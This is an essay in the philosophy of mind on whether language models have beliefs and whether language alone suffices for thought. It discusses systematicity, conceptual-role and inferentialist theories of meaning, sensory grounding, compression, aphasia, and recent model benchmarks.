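If a model's beliefs have contents that parallel the meanings of sentences, the beliefs must differ where those meanings differ. The belief that Jerry loves Paul must lead to different answers and actions from the belief that Paul loves Jerry. The logical relations must also carry over, so a model that believes the weather is wet and windy must be ready to rely on the weather being wet. Neither condition requires a belief to have a separate part for each word. Davidson compared using sentences to identify beliefs with using numbers to measure weight. Relations among the numbers match relations among the weights, even though the objects weighed don't contain numbers.

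A map can represent things we can state in sentences without being built like a sentence itself. If Ana puts a pin for Rome below a pin for Vienna, her map represents Rome as south of Vienna. If she swaps the pins, it represents Vienna as south of Rome, so the map is systematic. But no part of it stands for "is south of", and the arrangement that represents Rome as south of Vienna also represents Vienna as north of Rome. Othello-GPT's record of which discs belong to which player may be more like a map than a list of sentences.

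Fodor's defenders can reply that maps handle logic badly. No arrangement of pins represents that the treaty is in Rome *or* in Vienna, and a believer has to be able to think such things. This is a good reason to expect more in a model than an inner map, but the extra part need not be made of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn would add that a network without sentence-like states would be systematic only by luck. Training offers another explanation. People who write about Jerry loving Paul also write about Paul loving Jerry, so a network that can handle both will predict their text better. Different training might have produced a less systematic network, which matters for explaining why all human minds are systematic but much less for deciding whether a particular model can think both thoughts.

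## Whether language is enough for thought

If training on text can teach a network to tell "Jerry loves Paul" from "Paul loves Jerry", it may be able to teach much more. The claim that language is enough for thought could mean that a system can become a thinker by learning from language alone. It could also mean that anything that uses language competently is thinking, however it learned to do so. Or it could mean that language can be the medium of thought, so that someone who talks a problem through is thinking *in* the sentences, not just reporting thoughts she has had in some other form.

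Each claim could be true without the others. A network might learn everything it knows from text but think in lists of numbers. A warehouse robot might learn about crates by lifting them and still plan in English. Davidson held that thought requires language, but denied that words alone could produce a thinker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

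### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that a postage stamp needn't be a small piece of paper. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or print them larger than a house for very large packages, and intelligent ants might use a scent. Nobody has these in mind when learning the word, but we would recognise them as stamps because senders pay for them and attach them to letters to have the letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the word gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role, or its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role, important for "water" but not for "justice" or "perpetual motion machine".

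Physics provides another example. The equation f = m·a relates force, mass and acceleration without defining them. Most people who use it can't say what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass aren't meaningless.

If meaning is conceptual role, a model trained on text could acquire it, provided its internal states relate to one another roughly as ours do. Piantadosi and Hill think that text is good evidence of these relations because human concepts produced it, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity because gravity produces them. They cite work in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, that is, which colours are close to each other. In another experiment, models needed only a few examples to match their own arrangement to the real one.

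They apply the same idea to Bender and Koller's octopus, which can't pick out a coconut. They say it lacks part of the concept, as did everyone who used the word "water" before chemists discovered H₂O. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the octopus's words have no meaning at all. But the stamp example shows only that knowing what a word means isn't knowing a list of the things it applies to, and their argument needs more than that. "This is a stamp" is still true only if the thing is a stamp, and a theory of belief has to explain why. On Earth and Twin Earth in 1750, "water" had the same conceptual role but referred to different liquids. The colour experiments suggest a similar gap, since the models needed at least a few examples to connect their arrangement to actual colours.

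Inherited reference could fill the gap. A model's word "Balzac" might be about the novelist because the people who wrote its training text used the word to refer to him, while the word's relations to "novel", "Paris" and "Hańska" would determine how the model thinks of him. This combination is more plausible than either theory alone. To avoid strong holism, the role theorist would still have to say which relations matter.

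### Meaning from rules of inference

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, take a more radical view, based on the philosopher Robert Brandom's inferentialism. In this theory, a sentence's meaning consists in what follows from it, what it follows from, and the rules speakers hold one another to. Someone who says a ball is red has to accept that it is coloured, and others may object if she denies it. These rules are public, so Arai and Tsugawa think they can apply the theory to a model without first deciding whether it has a mind.

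They locate the rules for models partly in training on human rankings. Developers first train a second network to score answers. When raters prefer one answer to another, this network incurs the penalty

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

r₁ is its score for the preferred answer and r₂ its score for the other. If the preferred answer is 2 points ahead, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it is 2 points behind, the penalty is about 2.13. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The formula contains the raters' preferences but says nothing about whether an answer is true.

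Arai and Tsugawa accept the consequence and propose that truth for language models is a matter of consensus. They deny that truth conditions explain what models' sentences mean, because they think truth in a model is relative to its training data. They argue that if meaning were truth conditions, the sentences would be meaningless, which they find counterintuitive. But inherited reference avoids that result without changing what truth is. "Balzac married in Paris" would still be false even if every rater accepted it and every training document supported it.

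The ratings also differ from the practice Brandom describes, in which speakers can challenge one another, ask for reasons and withdraw what they said. A rater who prefers one answer changes the network's connection strengths without giving it a reason. A chatbot that defends its answer against a user's objection, or gives it up for a good reason, comes closer to following rules of inference. Inferentialism may therefore describe what a model must be able to do to understand a sentence, but it gives no reason to drop truth conditions.

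### Thinkers without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, finds roughly this argument behind many objections to language models:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. Therefore language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers attacks premise 2, starting from an example by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence fully formed, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that he can't feel them. Avicenna thinks the man would still affirm that he exists. But the man has senses, even though he isn't using them, so Chalmers instead imagines a *pure thinker*, which has never been able to sense anything and has no mental images. It might be an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and going on to prove that there are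 infinitely many primes.

Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what seems conceivable is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise. Externalism might provide such a reason. Putnam makes it plausible that nobody could have the concept of water without some connection to an environment, but his argument doesn't show that the same is true of the concept *two*. Similarly, sensory experience may be part of the concept *red*, but it is much less likely to be part of *two*. Someone might also suspect that all human thinking has a hidden basis in the senses, so that an AI system without senses would only "schmink". Chalmers replies that a system that schminked would be on a par with humans who think.

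Searle would grant that we can conceive of a machine going through the steps of a proof, but he would say that Chalmers just assumes the machine *judges* each step to be true. The example is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that running a program is ever enough for judgement. It does challenge people whose only reason for doubt is that the machine lacks senses, since they have to explain why a thought about primes needs eyes or ears.

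Chalmers acknowledges that a pure thinker's thoughts would be limited, and thoughts about primes are very different from thoughts about Balzac. He doesn't argue that language models think. They aren't pure thinkers, because they receive text from outside, and he defines sensing broadly enough to include receiving input from the environment. A defender of language models could therefore reject premise 1 as well.

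### Rothschild's argument from compression

Even if thought without senses is possible, text may not be able to teach a system to think. Daniel Rothschild's chapter *Language and Thought* (drafted in 2024, lightly revised in May 2026) treats the development of AI as a huge experiment on what language can do for a mind.

1. Systems that developers train extensively on natural language reason well across many domains, such as physical causes, numbers and people's aims.
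2. Systems that developers train without natural language reason well only in narrow domains.
3. The best explanation is that language describes situations compactly and abstractly enough to make general reasoning feasible for a computer.
4. Therefore language can greatly increase a system's power to reason, and it may have done so in humans.

Rothschild supports step 3 by comparing sizes. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" needs about 200 bits. A 15-second video of the theft needs about 12 million, most of which record details such as the thief's jacket. Prediction is also easier with words. A network that predicts text may have to choose among 100,000 tokens, but even a tiny black-and-white picture, 100 dots by 100, could be any of

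2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹⁰

images. Nearly all of these are random speckle that no camera would record, so the raw count exaggerates the difference, and Rothschild notes that what really matters is how predictable the data are. He also notes that compactness isn't enough. Chess notation is very compact, but it can describe only chess.

To illustrate step 1, Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened toilet roll on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off unless friction or an obstacle stopped it. He considers this cogent, if unsophisticated. But a toilet roll standing on its end would probably stay where it was, and ChatGPT's answer didn't cover that case. Someone picturing the table might well have thought of it.

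A serious alternative to step 3 is that language models may reason well because they learn from explanations, and the compactness of language may matter less. Text is compact, but it also contains conclusions that people have already reached. A cookbook, for example, often explains why a sauce curdles, whereas a video of it curdling doesn't. Rothschild recognises that a language model can't learn a language without also learning a great deal of information expressed in it. Researchers could test whether explanations or compactness matters more by training similar networks on equally compact texts, some with explanations and some with only descriptions of events.

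He also uses "reason" in a thin sense. For his purposes, a system reasons if it produces sensible inferences, and he sets aside whether it has the right mental states or connections to the world. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still agree with Searle that no language model believes anything.

### Adding language to a mind

In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett speculated that minds with language might be so different from minds without it that we shouldn't call both "minds". Rothschild thinks the success of language models supports the idea that language transforms a cognitive system, but he claims only that language makes some kinds of inference much easier. He accepts that infants and animals reason across several domains without words.

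Language models are an odd test of Dennett's conjecture, because he was speculating about adding language to a creature that already perceives and wants things, whereas a language model starts as a network with random connection strengths. Experiments on people test the conjecture more directly. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, cite studies in which people learned categories more easily when the categories had names, even though their experience was otherwise the same. Interfering with people's use of language made it harder for them to learn rules. People without number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live in a society that uses numbers.

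Lupyan and colleagues attribute these effects to what a vocabulary contains. Very few people could have invented number words, but nearly everyone can learn them. On their view, every language contains thousands of useful abstractions that earlier speakers worked out, and a child or a network can pick them up by learning the language. They propose testing this directly by comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using non-verbal versions of the same tasks. They predict that networks without language would struggle with analogies and with sophisticated understanding of other minds. This would be a better comparison than one between a chatbot and a Go program, because programmers designed the Go program only to play Go.

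### What newer models add

Rothschild wrote in 2024 that language models were weak at logic, mathematics and long arguments. That is now badly out of date for mathematics. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version.

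He also wrote that no AI system could learn a new video game as quickly as a person. ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments, measures a related ability. People can solve all the environments, but in March 2026 every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what stays in the model's context.

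These results strengthen Rothschild's first premise and do not affect the second, since Astra is a language model. But they are poor evidence that language *alone* is enough for thought, because developers also train current models with images, computer code and rewards for successful answers. Images provide sensory information. Code is text, but the result of running it depends on what the program does, not on what anyone wrote about it. A reward for a correct proof teaches a model which of its own attempts worked, something it couldn't learn just by predicting other people's proofs. Older models that learned almost entirely from text are a cleaner test of the claim about learning, though they reasoned much worse.

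Rothschild says that a network trained only on video would, for example, prove him wrong about systems without language if it could continue new videos in ways that showed good reasoning about causes, people's aims and numbers. In 2024 he wrote that no network had learned even intuitive physics from video alone. That now looks too strong, because networks in Meta's V-JEPA family can distinguish some physically possible events from impossible ones. These networks learn by predicting abstract features of missing parts of a video rather than every pixel. In his May 2026 note, Rothschild mentions V-JEPA 2 and says that it wouldn't significantly change his basic argument.

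He is right about the second premise, since recognising that a ball can't pass through a wall is a much narrower ability than reasoning about a ball, a debt and a grudge in one conversation. His explanation is less secure. If video networks can form useful abstractions on their own, language may be a short cut to general reasoning, and systems without it may catch up as their training improves.

### What aphasia shows

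A stroke can cause aphasia, the loss of much of a person's ability to produce and understand language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many cases of people with severe aphasia who can still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes, follow formal logic and work out what someone else believes. Consistent with these cases, brain scans of healthy adults show that certain areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, respond whenever people understand or produce sentences but are largely quiet during arithmetic, logic problems and thinking about other people's minds. Even reading computer code mainly engages other areas.

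Other studies are less favourable. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without it. The tasks required little or no language, and these were the average scores:

| Task | With aphasia | Without aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| Put pictures in order to tell a story | 34.8% | 60.8% |
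| Find what is missing from a picture | 49.0% | 68.5% |
| Match photographs of faces | 81% | 84% |

Only the difference in the story task, which requires the most reasoning, was statistically significant after adjustments for age, education, time since the stroke and the extent of the brain damage. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning. But the patients with aphasia had much more extensive damage, averaging about 136 cubic centimetres against 32 for those without aphasia, and the adjustment may not fully correct for that. By the test's own norms, 13.5 per cent of the patients with aphasia were significantly impaired on the story task and 18.9 per cent on the missing-part task. If loss of language mainly harmed reasoning, more of them should have been impaired on the story task than on the missing-part task.

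There is similar doubt about the claim that people with aphasia have trouble attending to one feature at a time, as when grouping cherries with bricks because both are red. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* reports this difficulty in some people with severe word-finding problems but not in others, and suggests that damage to areas that control attention may cause it. So the evidence that adults need language to reason is weak, and a single person who reasons well with very little language is enough to show that it isn't always necessary.

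Aphasia doesn't refute Davidson, though, because his claim was about creatures that had never had a language. Deaf children who grow up without access to sign language are a better test. Fedorenko and colleagues say that such people can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some abilities develop late. Lupyan and colleagues emphasise these children's difficulties with spatial reasoning and understanding other minds. Baldo and colleagues describe a deaf woman known as Chelsea, who had no access to language until she got hearing aids at 32. She did well on several visual tasks but badly on ones that required reasoning. Her case suggests that early language helps reasoning to develop, but it is hard to separate the effect of lacking language from the effects of everything else she missed by not being able to talk to anyone.

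None of this shows whether language is *sufficient* for thought. If Ana can reach the top floor by the stairs, the lift isn't necessary, but it may still be enough. Likewise, people who think without language show that language isn't necessary for thought, but a system could still learn to think from language. Some critics of AI have missed this distinction. Benjamin Riley used the work of Fedorenko and colleagues to argue that language models only imitate communication and don't reason. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to his article, points out that two abilities can use separate parts of the brain even though language carries a great deal of information about how people reason.

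Fedorenko and colleagues argue separately that language isn't sufficient for thought. They say that people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome can have intellectual disabilities but an intact basic grasp of words and grammar, and that schizophrenia can impair reasoning but spare language. They conclude that an intact language system doesn't bring the ability to think with it "for free". This is good evidence that fluent language doesn't guarantee good reasoning in humans. But all these people have thoughts. A woman with Williams syndrome who says that the bus is late presumably believes that it is. The cases therefore don't show that something could use language competently without thinking at all. They also don't show what a large artificial network could learn from text, since a network has no separate, pre-existing reasoning system that could be damaged or spared.

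### Formal and functional competence

In 2024 Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Fedorenko and others applied the distinction between language and thought to language models. They distinguished formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to understand and use the language in the world and also requires knowledge and reasoning. Mahowald told The New York Times (2024) that fluent, grammatical text may or may not have coherent thought underneath.

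Rothschild illustrates formal competence alone by imagining a system that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but it doesn't answer the question. If competent use of language meant only this, it would clearly not be thinking. If it includes functional competence, the claim that using language competently is thinking becomes more plausible but much less informative, because we have already counted reasoning as part of using language.

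The distinction does help to describe what models get wrong. In Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues' 2025 symposium *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, Ivanova reported that models easily distinguish possible events from impossible ones but are less reliable about which possible events are likely. A model might rule out an onion chopping a cook but fail to rate a doctor examining a patient as more likely than a patient examining a doctor. She also found consistent gaps in models' physical and spatial knowledge, but a surprising amount of knowledge about social concepts. We would expect this pattern if people seldom write down how objects fit and move. Later models may have filled some of these gaps, but a model that did so by learning from images would not have learned from language alone.

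Lupyan and colleagues object to a deeper division between the two competences. A model probably uses different internal mechanisms to make verbs agree and to diagnose a patient, because the tasks make different demands, but they say it would be a mistake to conclude that its ability to diagnose patients is independent of language. They are right, and their point is compatible with the distinction, because two abilities can be learned from the same text even though a model can have one without the other.

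### Talking a problem through

Plato described thinking as a conversation the soul has with itself. Brain scans are evidence that not all thought is like this, because the brain's language areas show little activity during many kinds of thinking. But adults may still do some of their thinking in words, and a machine could rely on words much more than people do. The linguist Jeffrey Watumull goes further, arguing in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them.

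In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Cameron Buckner starts from a disagreement between two psychologists about young children who talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought this was immature conversation, which children outgrow. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and gradually became silent inner speech. For example, a child learning to tie her shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears, which helps her remember the order of the steps and focus on the right loop.

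Buckner proposes using language models in the same way, as one component of a larger system. He thinks a model trained only on text is a poor candidate for a thinker by itself because it has no lasting memory of its own past, no single point of view from which it perceives things, no stable goals and no spatial imagination. Other components could supply these, and the language model could describe problems in useful terms and coordinate the parts. Some agents already have several of these components.

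Models that write out their steps provide some evidence that part of thinking can be done in words. Rothschild thinks that their success supports his view, and Lupyan and colleagues compare the written steps to inner speech. But at the 2025 symposium, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths discussed tasks on which models did worse when they wrote out their reasoning. To find them, he and his colleagues had looked at tasks on which thinking makes people do worse.

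Buckner's proposal implies that we should count the whole agent as the thinker, not just its language model. A rhyme helps a child tie her shoes only because she also has hands, laces and a wish to get the shoes on, and it is the child who thinks about the shoes, not the rhyme. To find out how much of an artificial agent's thinking depends on words, researchers could switch off its language model, much as a stroke can take away a person's language, and see which problems the rest of the system can still solve.
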